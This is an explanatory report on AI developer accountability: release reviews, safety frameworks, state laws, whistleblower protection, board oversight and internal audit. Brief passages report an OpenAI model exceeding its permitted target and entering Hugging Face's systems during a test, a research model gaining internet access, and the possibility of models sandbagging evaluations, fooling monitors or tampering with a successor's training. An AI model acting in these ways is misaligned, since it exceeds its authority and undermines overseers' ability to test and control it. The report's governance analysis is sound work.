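# How AI developers are held to account: release review, whistleblower protection and disclosure of internal governance

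## What accountability means for an AI developer

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and they also run most of the tests of what those models can do and how they might cause harm. Accountability means that these companies have to explain their conduct to someone who can question the explanation, judge it and impose consequences. The mechanisms for this include internal reviews before a model's release, internal audits, testing by outside organisations, legal protection for staff who report problems, promises to governments, and published reports.

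The companies in question are frontier developers, which train AI models that are among the most capable. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, trains its own models, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok. Microsoft, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia also develop models, though they come up less often in disputes about accountability.

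### Why outsiders rely on the companies' own accounts

A road-safety agency can buy a car and crash-test it, but no agency can do the same with an AI model that its developer has not released, because the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are stored on computers the developer controls. The developer also holds the test results and the records of what went wrong during testing. Release only partly solves this problem, because the public can use most leading models only through a chat window or programming interface, without access to the weights, and does not learn about tests that the company ran and chose not to report.

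The gap is widest for internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes an international panel of experts, which found that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes questions for developers to answer, whose answers outsiders do not know. They include how long the models work without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, how many employees have access, and whether the company has tried to get a model to fool the systems that monitor it. Developers do volunteer some figures. For example, Anthropic disclosed that its staff experienced an average fourfold gain in productivity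 from a model named Mythos Preview, which is useful to know, although nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the measurement.

Companies have real reasons for some of this secrecy. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that details of how a company uses its models can reveal its research plans to competitors, and that details of safeguards can help an attacker, or a misbehaving model, get round them. They propose that companies publish summaries and show the sensitive material to regulators and trusted third parties. This seems sensible, though the public would have to rely on whoever saw the full version.

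In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma for lawmakers: early rules may entrench policies that do not work, and late rules may leave people exposed to serious harm. Better evidence would ease the choice, but the companies hold much of the expertise needed to produce it. Apart from managers, the companies' staff are best placed to supply that evidence. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that employees see the risks first and cannot speak freely about them.

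### From training to release

A developer first trains a model through a very large computation that sets its weights, then shapes its behavior with further rounds of training. The developer can test the model during this process. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies had rules on when to test, typically during training, before deployment and after it.

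Internal deployment comes next and can last months. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before the public launch. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. Delaney and colleagues believe the period has shortened since GPT-4, but their evidence is weak. Their three-week figure for GPT-5 is how long METR had access to the model, and OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer.

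During those weeks the company is already using the model internally. The model may write code, help run safety tests or produce training data for its successor, and this work requires access to systems that customers don't use. Some employees use versions without the public product's safety filters. A model can also harm outsiders before any release decision. In July 2026, an OpenAI model got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

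Before release, an AI developer formally examines the model's risks and safeguards in a pre-deployment review. It usually publishes the results in a model report, which many companies call a system card. The developer can also limit who gets the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity partners and did not plan to offer it generally, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. After release, the developer watches for misuse, responds to incidents and modifies the model. Its staff also keep using the model internally, sometimes with wider access than customers have.

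Someone could check the company's decisions when it starts a training run, opens the model to wide internal use, releases the model or a substantially modified version, or decides after an incident whether to withdraw it. American state law applies mostly at release. California's SB 53, a 2025 act on frontier developers, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly for evaluation (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The act therefore does not require a developer to publish a report on a model that only the developer uses.

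SB 53 does cover internal use before release in two ways. A large developer must publish a document explaining how it reviews the risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", and it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. But the act does not define "extensively", so the company is the first to decide whether its internal use is extensive. The summaries can also come too late to cover internal use before a model is announced. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it, a period that would fit between two quarterly summaries. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found nearly identical provisions in New York's law. On their reading, European Union law offers several routes to covering internal deployment, but nobody has yet tested the limits of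 that coverage.

### Accountability as a relation

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration professor Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relation between two parties, an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what it did. The forum can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may suffer consequences. Bovens proposed this narrow meaning because he objected to how loosely people use the word, applying it to almost anything good that an institution might do. Much later work has adopted his definition.

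Bovens wrote about the institutions of the European Union, but his scheme also fits a company fairly well. The forum for an AI developer might be its own board, a regulator, a court or a newspaper. The obligation can be legal or informal, and an actor can impose it on itself, as when an organisation volunteers for an audit. Someone other than the forum can impose the consequences. For example, an ombudsman who finds mismanagement often has no power to punish it, and leaves that to a parliament that can put pressure on the minister.

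Bovens argues that transparency is not enough for accountability, because a document can be public without anyone in particular scrutinising it. Consultation does not count either, because a company that asks the public for comments on a future policy is gathering advice, whereas accountability concerns past conduct. Accountability still affects future conduct, since an actor that expects hard questions will often adjust its plans beforehand.

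Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the threat of consequences. Some hold that reporting, justification and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is merely providing information with no commitment attached. For AI developers this seems the better view, because they already publish a great deal, and a reader with no power over the company can do little when the contents are bad. But Bovens counts damaging publicity as a consequence, so a company that endures a week of hostile headlines has faced one, whether or not the headlines were damaging enough to change its behaviour. It is therefore necessary to ask what the consequence is as well as whether one exists.

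Bovens's definition also leaves the yardstick in the background. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications that use language models, builds on the same definition and makes the standards for judging conduct an element in their own right, alongside the actor, the forum, the process of explanation and what follows from it. From these two accounts one can derive four questions to put to any mechanism that is supposed to hold an AI developer to account:

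1. What standard applies?
2. Who supplies the information?
3. Who judges it?
4. What follows from a bad judgment?

A body that holds an AI developer to account needs a standard to judge it against. Without one, it can express displeasure but cannot find a breach. The source of its information matters more than it would for a government ministry, because outsiders can find out so little about an AI developer for themselves. If the company supplies all the information, even a strict body sees only what the company chose to measure and report. The body also needs the technical knowledge to judge correctly and enough independence to reach an unwelcome conclusion. The consequences for the developer range from an awkward meeting to a fine or a veto over the release.

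A model report that a company publishes voluntarily barely counts as accountability on Bovens's definition. The company sets its own standard and supplies the information, the judge is anyone who happens to read the report, and a bad judgment leads at worst to embarrassment.

Within an AI company, one team trains the model, another tests it, a third builds the safeguards and an executive approves the release, so an outsider may struggle to establish who made a bad decision. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Courts and regulators often avoid it by holding the organisation as a whole responsible, which is simpler but may mean that the individuals who made the decision face no consequences.

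### Laws, commitments and company policies

The answers to the four questions depend heavily on where a rule comes from. A law binds a company whether or not it agrees, and a public authority or a court can enforce it. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes to a government or the public without being legally required to. A company policy is a rule that the company writes for itself and can change. A company that breaks a commitment or its own policy usually risks only its reputation, unless a law gives the commitment or policy legal force.

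Safety frameworks have passed through all three forms. In these documents, a developer states which capabilities it regards as dangerous, what safeguards they call for and who decides. They began as company policies in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily committed to adopting them, and four more joined later. By March 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks. California and New York then made them a legal duty for the largest developers. Both legislatures reasoned that although the leading companies had adopted frameworks voluntarily, not every developer was giving the public consistent and sufficient information.

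Four legal texts come up repeatedly:

- California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, obliges large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, obliges frontier developers to report serious incidents to the state, and protects certain employees who report dangers.
- New York's RAISE Act, in the amended text from the New York State Senate (2026), imposes similar duties and gives the job of implementing them to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services; it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Wiley.
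- The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks that those models pose, and its Code of Practice sets out one way to comply, which binds only the companies that sign it.
- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that US senators introduced on 15 May 2025 according to the official record in U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect AI workers who report serious dangers even where nobody has broken a law.

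The whistleblower bill is still only a proposal, and other federal AI bills have not passed either. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that Congress had three such bills and no timetable for a vote on any of them. This makes the state laws more important, although they cover few companies. Both apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenues above $500 million.

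Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability that can be monitored and enforced. Measured against the four questions, the attempt is about half complete. The act provides a judge, since the state's attorney general can take a developer to court, and a consequence, in the form of civil penalties. However, the standard is still largely the company's own. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither state sets a minimum for what a framework must promise, and a developer may weaken its framework so long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because the law holds each company to its own framework, different companies can face different requirements, even on basic matters. In METR's March 2025 comparison, eight of the twelve frameworks contained conditions for halting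 a deployment and seven contained conditions for halting development.

The information still comes mainly from the company, and assessments of SB 53 differ on how well the act provides for checking it. Ziosi and colleagues present the act as a "trust but verify" law, under which companies design their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims. The campaign group ARI, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), objects that the act provides no systematic way to check those claims, so enforcement has to wait for press reports, whistleblower tips or the attorney general's own suspicions. ARI's reading is closer to the text, because California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and must review developers' incident reports but has no standing duty to inspect developers or test models. Ziosi and colleagues also write that the state will need to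 strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

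## How a company decides whether to release a model

A developer that follows its own safety framework reviews a model in a fixed order. It decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous, tests whether the new model has them, assesses its safeguards, and judges the residual risk (the risk that remains with those safeguards in place). Advisers then make a recommendation, an executive decides, and the developer records the reasons.

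OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a company policy whose second version dates from April 2025, describes these steps in enough detail to follow a model through them. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers much of the same material for regulators in California and the European Union. OpenAI applies the two together.

### The steps of a review

Before a model is finished, staff write threat models, which describe how a particular ability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tests for a risk at every major release only if the harm is also plausible, measurable, beyond what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. In April 2025, three areas met these criteria: biological and chemical weapons,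 cyberattacks, and the use of AI to speed up AI research.

Each area has two capability thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold makes a known route to severe harm significantly easier. In biology, for example, it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological weapon. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of threat, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, but a Critical model needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

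A risk cannot stop a release under this framework unless it is on the list. OpenAI took persuasion off the list in April 2025, arguing that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that usage rules could deal with it. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has to satisfy the EU's Code of Practice, covers manipulation again, but OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory and prefers to watch for manipulation after release. OpenAI also works with two definitions of catastrophe. The one in the later document came from legislators and sets a much lower threshold, counting any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

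OpenAI reviews every frontier model it plans to release. It also reviews agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) if they substantially advance what AI can do, even when only staff will use them. Changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights, can trigger a new review. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, runs most of the process and decides whether a model needs review when that is unclear.

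In 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not "notably more capable" than earlier models and therefore did not need a comprehensive assessment, according to a comparison of companies' frameworks by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Anthropic instead ran automated tests and compared the model with its earlier ones. This is a sensible way to save effort for more dangerous models, but it means that the developer judges how capable a model is before running its fullest tests.

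Testing starts with automated evaluations, each with a warning score set in advance. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses a request and gives it the best software tools available, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals and would use such tools. The company treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since people often find better ways to use a model later. If the scores stay below the warning level, the advisory group can conclude that the model has not reached the threshold. If they exceed it, the group can order a "deep dive", in which experts try to misuse the model or outside organisations run their own studies.

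A low test score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. Results are unreliable if the model may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's approach is to find a testing method that overcomes this problem or to assume that the model is more capable than it appeared. Staff put the results, and any doubts about them, in a Capabilities Report for the advisory group.

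The next document is the Safeguards Report. For each way the harm could occur, staff identify a safeguard, a method of measuring how well it works and a minimum result. If the threat is a malicious user, the company might argue that the model reliably refuses, that monitors would catch the misuse in time, or that only trustworthy customers have access. For a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions, the company might argue that the model cannot carry out the harm alone, or that human and automated oversight would stop it. The report must also estimate the remaining risk and state the limits of its evidence.

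OpenAI used to check safeguards by rerunning the capability tests with the safeguards on. It dropped this method in 2025 and called it flawed. The likely reason is that a model can refuse every question in a test and still answer a cleverly reworded one.

The advisory group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release. This step matters most but is also the vaguest, because OpenAI gives no maximum probability of disaster that it would accept. The *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that OpenAI considers both the scale and the probability of harm and leaves a safety margin. As part of that margin, the company has treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence of this but could not rule it out.

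The recommendation goes to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone they designate, who accepts or refuses the residual risk. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI writes a justification that includes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Those conditions give a later reviewer something to check, which makes the document more useful than a plain approval. For example, if OpenAI had justified a release by limiting who could use the model, it would have to reconsider the decision when it widened access.

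The public sees a model report with the test results and some of the reasoning, which OpenAI may redact for safety or to protect its intellectual property. Employees can ask for a summary of the tests and of the advisory group's recommendation.

### Who recommends and who decides

The table compares six companies' arrangements as their frameworks stood in 2025. Most of it comes from the Future of Life Institute, but the Microsoft row is based on the company's own Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025.

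| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board, which can reverse the decision |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer, who also shares in the decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which receive the decision before the company proceeds |
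| Google DeepMind | Not specified | "Appropriate" governance bodies, such as its safety councils | Not specified |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with a wider review group if needed | A leadership team whose members Meta does not name | Not specified |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and its safeguards | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | The board, through its general oversight |
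| xAI | Not specified, though individual staff "own" particular risks | Not specified | Not specified |

OpenAI and Anthropic tie the decision to their chief executives, so it is at least clear whom to blame. This partly solves what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to a decision. Anthropic also gives a share in the decision to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who makes sure that the company follows its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. This is stronger than only asking for the officer's advice, but it means that the same person helps make decisions and checks that they comply with the policy.

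Google DeepMind comes closest to giving a safety body a veto, because its councils review and approve the response once a model reaches an alert threshold. But the company lists three councils as examples, joined by "and/or", so an outsider cannot tell which of them has to agree. This description comes from version 2.0 of Google's framework, which a newer version replaced in September 2025.

xAI's framework is the weakest of the six on this point. It ties restrictions to benchmark scores and allows the company to shut systems down temporarily, but does not explain how anyone reaches a decision to deploy. It also warns that "the expected benefits of model deployment may outweigh the risks identified" by a benchmark. That may well be true of a particular benchmark, but without a named decision-maker nobody has the job of showing it.

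OpenAI's advisory group is weaker than it looks on paper. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who has the final say within the group. OpenAI also specifies that leadership can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". In terms of Bovens's definition of accountability, the executive who has to explain the decision chooses the people who question it. The group can still be useful because its members are insiders who know the models and can get answers quickly, and because an executive who overrules them leaves a record that the board can read. But the group only advises, so any real check on the chief executive has to come from the directors.

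The quality of the review also depends on the staff who prepare the reports. OpenAI's Preparedness team prepared them for GPT-5 in 2025. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had split up the team and given its areas of work to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied having disbanded the team and told The Next Web that research leaders for each risk area all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The two accounts describe much the same arrangement. It is unclear whether people spread across several teams can resist pressure to meet a launch date as well as a single team could. That depends on how much authority Jain has.

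### GPT-6 Astra as a worked example

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the first model the company has rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI had set the threshold for that rating more than a year earlier. A model meets it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also meets it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

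On 7 August OpenAI announced that Astra's recent test results were strong enough that the company "cannot rule out" Critical capability. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company paused some internal work on the model, tightened its security and arranged for government agencies and safety groups to help with testing. OpenAI was following the precautionary rule, since it acted before establishing that the model had reached the threshold.

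It is less clear whether the company did everything its framework required. OpenAI had promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The April 2025 text gives examples of safeguards only for High models, and OpenAI wrote there that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. In August OpenAI halted only the work on Astra that fell short of its new controls. Constantin presents these steps as following the framework, and they do if the new controls meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself decides.

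Under the procedure, the test results then go in a Capabilities Report and the case for the protections goes in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public model report, came out on 3 September. It includes a section on the model's internal deployment, a Preparedness assessment, and the results of alignment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

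The evidence for the rating was strong. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), experts testing the model had it find previously unknown flaws in a web browser and the core of an operating system, and it built working attacks on them.

The evidence on safeguards was more mixed. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described a new test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards of the public product, and Astra did so in none. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test around one known failure, and new failures may look different. InfoQ noted that the system card reported a substantial decline in how well people can monitor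 the model through its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Monitoring is one of the arguments OpenAI's framework relies on for misaligned models, so the decline weakens part of the case.

OpenAI ultimately decided to release Astra with conditions. The model went first to a limited group of organisations and was due to reach paying ChatGPT users within days. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026), a Japanese report, adds that OpenAI restricted the general version to defensive security work and planned to open the more advanced functions in stages, through a programme for defenders called Daybreak. In the framework's terms, the company relied partly on refusals and partly on limiting who could use the dangerous abilities.

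OpenAI released the model 27 days after its "cannot rule out" statement. Boaz Barak, one of its safety researchers, said in August that he was proud that the company was erring on the side of caution. Fadilpašić (2026) was less approving in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, and the full headline emphasises that OpenAI released the model "anyway". Both descriptions are fair. The framework requires more safeguards for a dangerous capability, but it doesn't treat any capability as too dangerous to release. The decision therefore depended on whether the safeguards were good enough, which OpenAI judged for itself.

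### Reviewing training and staff use

A review just before release comes late if the company's own staff have been using the model for weeks. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether outside safety tests had come before or after broad internal deployment. Three gave a clear answer. One had completed the tests beforehand and another afterwards. The third had completed some beforehand, covering cyberattacks, scheming and whether a model understands its own situation.

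The companies' rules on internal use differed just as much. One company told the institute that it had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployments, while another said it required the same effort as for a public release. OpenAI cited its Preparedness Framework and the extra safeguards it would apply to Critical models, and added that it had no such models at the time.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult tasks for long periods. OpenAI opened the model to limited internal use, saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had not detected, and suspended access. It then used those failures to write new tests. Limiting the internal use was a good decision, because fewer people were relying on the model when it went wrong. But the episode shows that a model can pass a review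 because nobody has yet thought of the right test.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) goes further, arguing that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear during internal deployment, for example if a misaligned model tampers with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and testing a finished model doesn't show whether staff respond properly to warnings. Apollo sells safety testing and monitoring, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has no such commercial interest, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

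By then, OpenAI's reviews had begun to stop training as well as releases. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards success. OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra, and used the time to strengthen its research systems and monitoring. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

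OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. On 29 September, Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that the company had also withdrawn the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1. These were real setbacks for a company competing with others, but OpenAI chose them itself and decided when each pause should end.

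The company also wanted a better document for deciding whether to release a model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, already use safety cases. Unlike a test report, which can list results without drawing a conclusion, a safety case has to state its conclusion, break it down into smaller claims and give evidence for each. Reviewers can then challenge individual claims. If the case relies on monitors to catch bad behaviour, for example, a reviewer can ask how often they failed in trials.

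AI companies were already familiar with the idea. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes a similar requirement for an "affirmative case" that identifies the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels.

OpenAI applied the idea at an earlier stage, during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaved. The company described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, and it doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those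 for aircraft. A run could therefore go ahead on documentation that falls short of a safety case. OpenAI was still working on a framework to formalise the practices.

By 18 November, OpenAI had a procedure, set out in *Managing frontier AI risk*, for reviewing a model before it moves from research to staff use and again before release. During research, the main concern is keeping the model contained. Before staff use, the company tests whether the model behaves as intended, then monitors it closely. The review before release adds protection against misuse by the public. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which came out a day earlier, reflects this staged approach in a small way by placing its section on internal deployment before the results on dangerous capabilities.

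A review before staff use can still be rushed. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a minimum wait set by law. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of a model version with an auditor, and could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to ninety. The proposal lets training continue during the wait, because blocking it would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. An auditor could lift the wait in an emergency.

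An outsider could check whether a developer had observed a fixed ten-day wait before release without understanding the model. Some models need far more than ten days of review and others far less, and the rule would not guarantee that the developer used the time well. But it would prevent one common failure, running out of time for the review.

### Bypassed, rushed and softened reviews

The best-known case of a company skipping a review dates from late 2022. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models. In June 2024 the New York Times reported former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's claim that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval.

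Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it corrected this and confirmed that Bing had run small trials that mixed in results from an early version of the model. It also acknowledged that the joint board had not reviewed the trials beforehand, though it said approval came later. The harm seems to have been slight, and GPT-4 was much less capable than the models of 2026. The case is important because the public learned of it about eighteen months later, from a former employee, and because the company's first answer was wrong.

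The joint board seems to have continued after the episode. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists a "DSB", presumably the same board, among the company's internal governance bodies, alongside the Safety Advisory Group and the directors' safety committee. The Preparedness Framework of the same year gives the board no role in the release decision, so OpenAI's published rules do not make clear whether a release still needs its approval.

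A company can also complete a review but rush it. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date. According to the newspaper, staff were invited to the launch party before the tests had begun, and one person said the company had "basically failed at the process". OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of its Preparedness team said that the week was enough to complete the tests but was not the best way to do them, and that the company was rethinking its approach.

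These statements are compatible, because the team may have finished every test on its list and still have had no time to investigate a surprising result. The launch party is more worrying than the week of testing, because it suggests that managers already considered the outcome settled. GPT-4o turned out not to have the dangerous abilities in question, but the company could not have known that when it set the date. OpenAI's later framework also sets no minimum length for testing.

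A company's framework can also openly allow it to lower its own standard. OpenAI's framework lets the company reduce its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the reduction publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 had a similar provision in a footnote, under which the company would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

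There is a serious argument for these clauses. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent few attacks and inconvenience legitimate customers. A more careful company that loses customers may also lose influence over how the industry behaves. OpenAI says it included the condition about staying more protective to avoid a race to the bottom.

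But the condition does little to prevent such a race. A company can be more protective than a reckless rival and still take large risks, and if several companies have the same clause, each reduction can help justify the next. The developer that wants to relax its safeguards is also the one that judges whether this would add little risk. The added risk may be larger than this reasoning implies, because a second unprotected model gives attackers another option when the first one fails or its developer fixes it.

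A rival's conduct can also lower the standard without the formal clause. In its ordinary judgments of residual risk, the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. OpenAI must announce any use of the formal clause, but the framework does not require it to announce this comparison. A rival's carelessness could therefore make a release look more acceptable without anyone outside OpenAI knowing that it had played a part.

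A rule that binds every developer would remove much of the reason for such clauses. In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026), Microsoft calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release and complains of a race "being run without rules". Microsoft would have to submit any such models of its own, and it would also benefit if its competitors had to submit theirs. If governments adopted the proposal, a developer could no longer go from threat model to release solely on its own judgment.

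## Internal audit and board oversight

Large companies usually have two checks on a chief executive's decisions besides the advisers the chief executive appoints. An internal audit function tests whether the company's controls work, and the board of directors can overrule or replace the chief executive.

### The three lines model

Companies in many industries divide responsibility for a risk using the "three lines" model, whose standard version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors, an international professional association. The first line is the teams whose work creates the risk, and they have to control it day to day. The second line is specialists in risk, security and compliance, who set rules for the first line and monitor whether it follows them. The third line is internal audit, which tests the work of both and reports to the board, making it harder for managers to hide a bad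 result.

In a bank, for example, a lending team approves loans, a credit-risk department sets the limits, and auditors later check a sample of loan files to see whether the team kept to those limits. At a frontier developer, the first line would be the teams that train models, release them and run the research computers. The second would include the staff who maintain the safety framework and review the evidence for a release, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Internal auditors would check whether the tests took place, whether the reports to the chief executive left anything out, and whether anyone released a model without approval. They would not decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

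AI companies do not always separate the first two lines of defense. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, for example, has a role in both and so, unlike an internal auditor, cannot give the board an independent view of whether a release decision followed the rules.

### A design for internal audit

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, worked out what this third line might look like. They found little evidence that anyone was checking whether AI companies followed their own safety frameworks. Outside organisations tested particular models, and other firms certified the companies' information security, but neither covered a company's decision-making as a whole. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice also have a regulatory reason to fill this gap, because they must make someone responsible for assessing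 how well they manage the most serious risks, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body.

This conceptual paper draws on professional auditing standards and research on AI governance to list the options for four design decisions and compare their costs and benefits. It does not test the design at an AI company, so its ratings of cost and disruption are informed estimates.

Auditors can examine the model (whether a test of hacking ability measures real ability, for example), the systems around it (whether the monitors would catch misuse) or the way people make decisions about it (whether the right person saw the results). Gomez and colleagues expect audits of models to need the scarcest experts and their findings to go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways past the safeguards. Audits of decision-making are cheaper and stay valid for longer, but they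 can miss a technical failure. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and written procedures for incidents, yet it failed to fix a known software flaw, which attackers exploited in 2017. Auditing all three gives the most durable result but costs the most.

The company also has to decide who carries out the audits. Its own employees can see secret material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt their impartiality. If they come from the safety teams, they may audit controls that they helped to design. An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but the company has to share its secrets, and the firm may also hope to sell it consultancy. The paper favours a mixture, in which a chief audit executive, who is an employee, plans the audits and brings in outside specialists where needed. This person reports directly to the board, which also approves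 the plan.

How often to audit is harder to settle. Auditors in other industries typically review high-risk areas once a year, but the paper cites an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days. An annual audit could therefore examine safeguards that the company has since replaced twice. More frequent audits take safety staff away from safety work. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual reviews for stable matters such as who holds decision rights, rapid six-to-eight-week reviews after an incident, and automated checks for controls that change quickly.

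The last decision is how much access auditors get, which determines how much an audit can establish. An auditor who sees only policies and organisation charts learns what the company intends. Internal procedures show whether a control is well designed, but auditors need interviews, incident records and system logs to tell whether it works. Model weights and detailed test results are the most dangerous material to share, so the paper proposes giving auditors time-limited access to them in monitored rooms with no outside network connection. If the company still refuses, the auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what they could not check.

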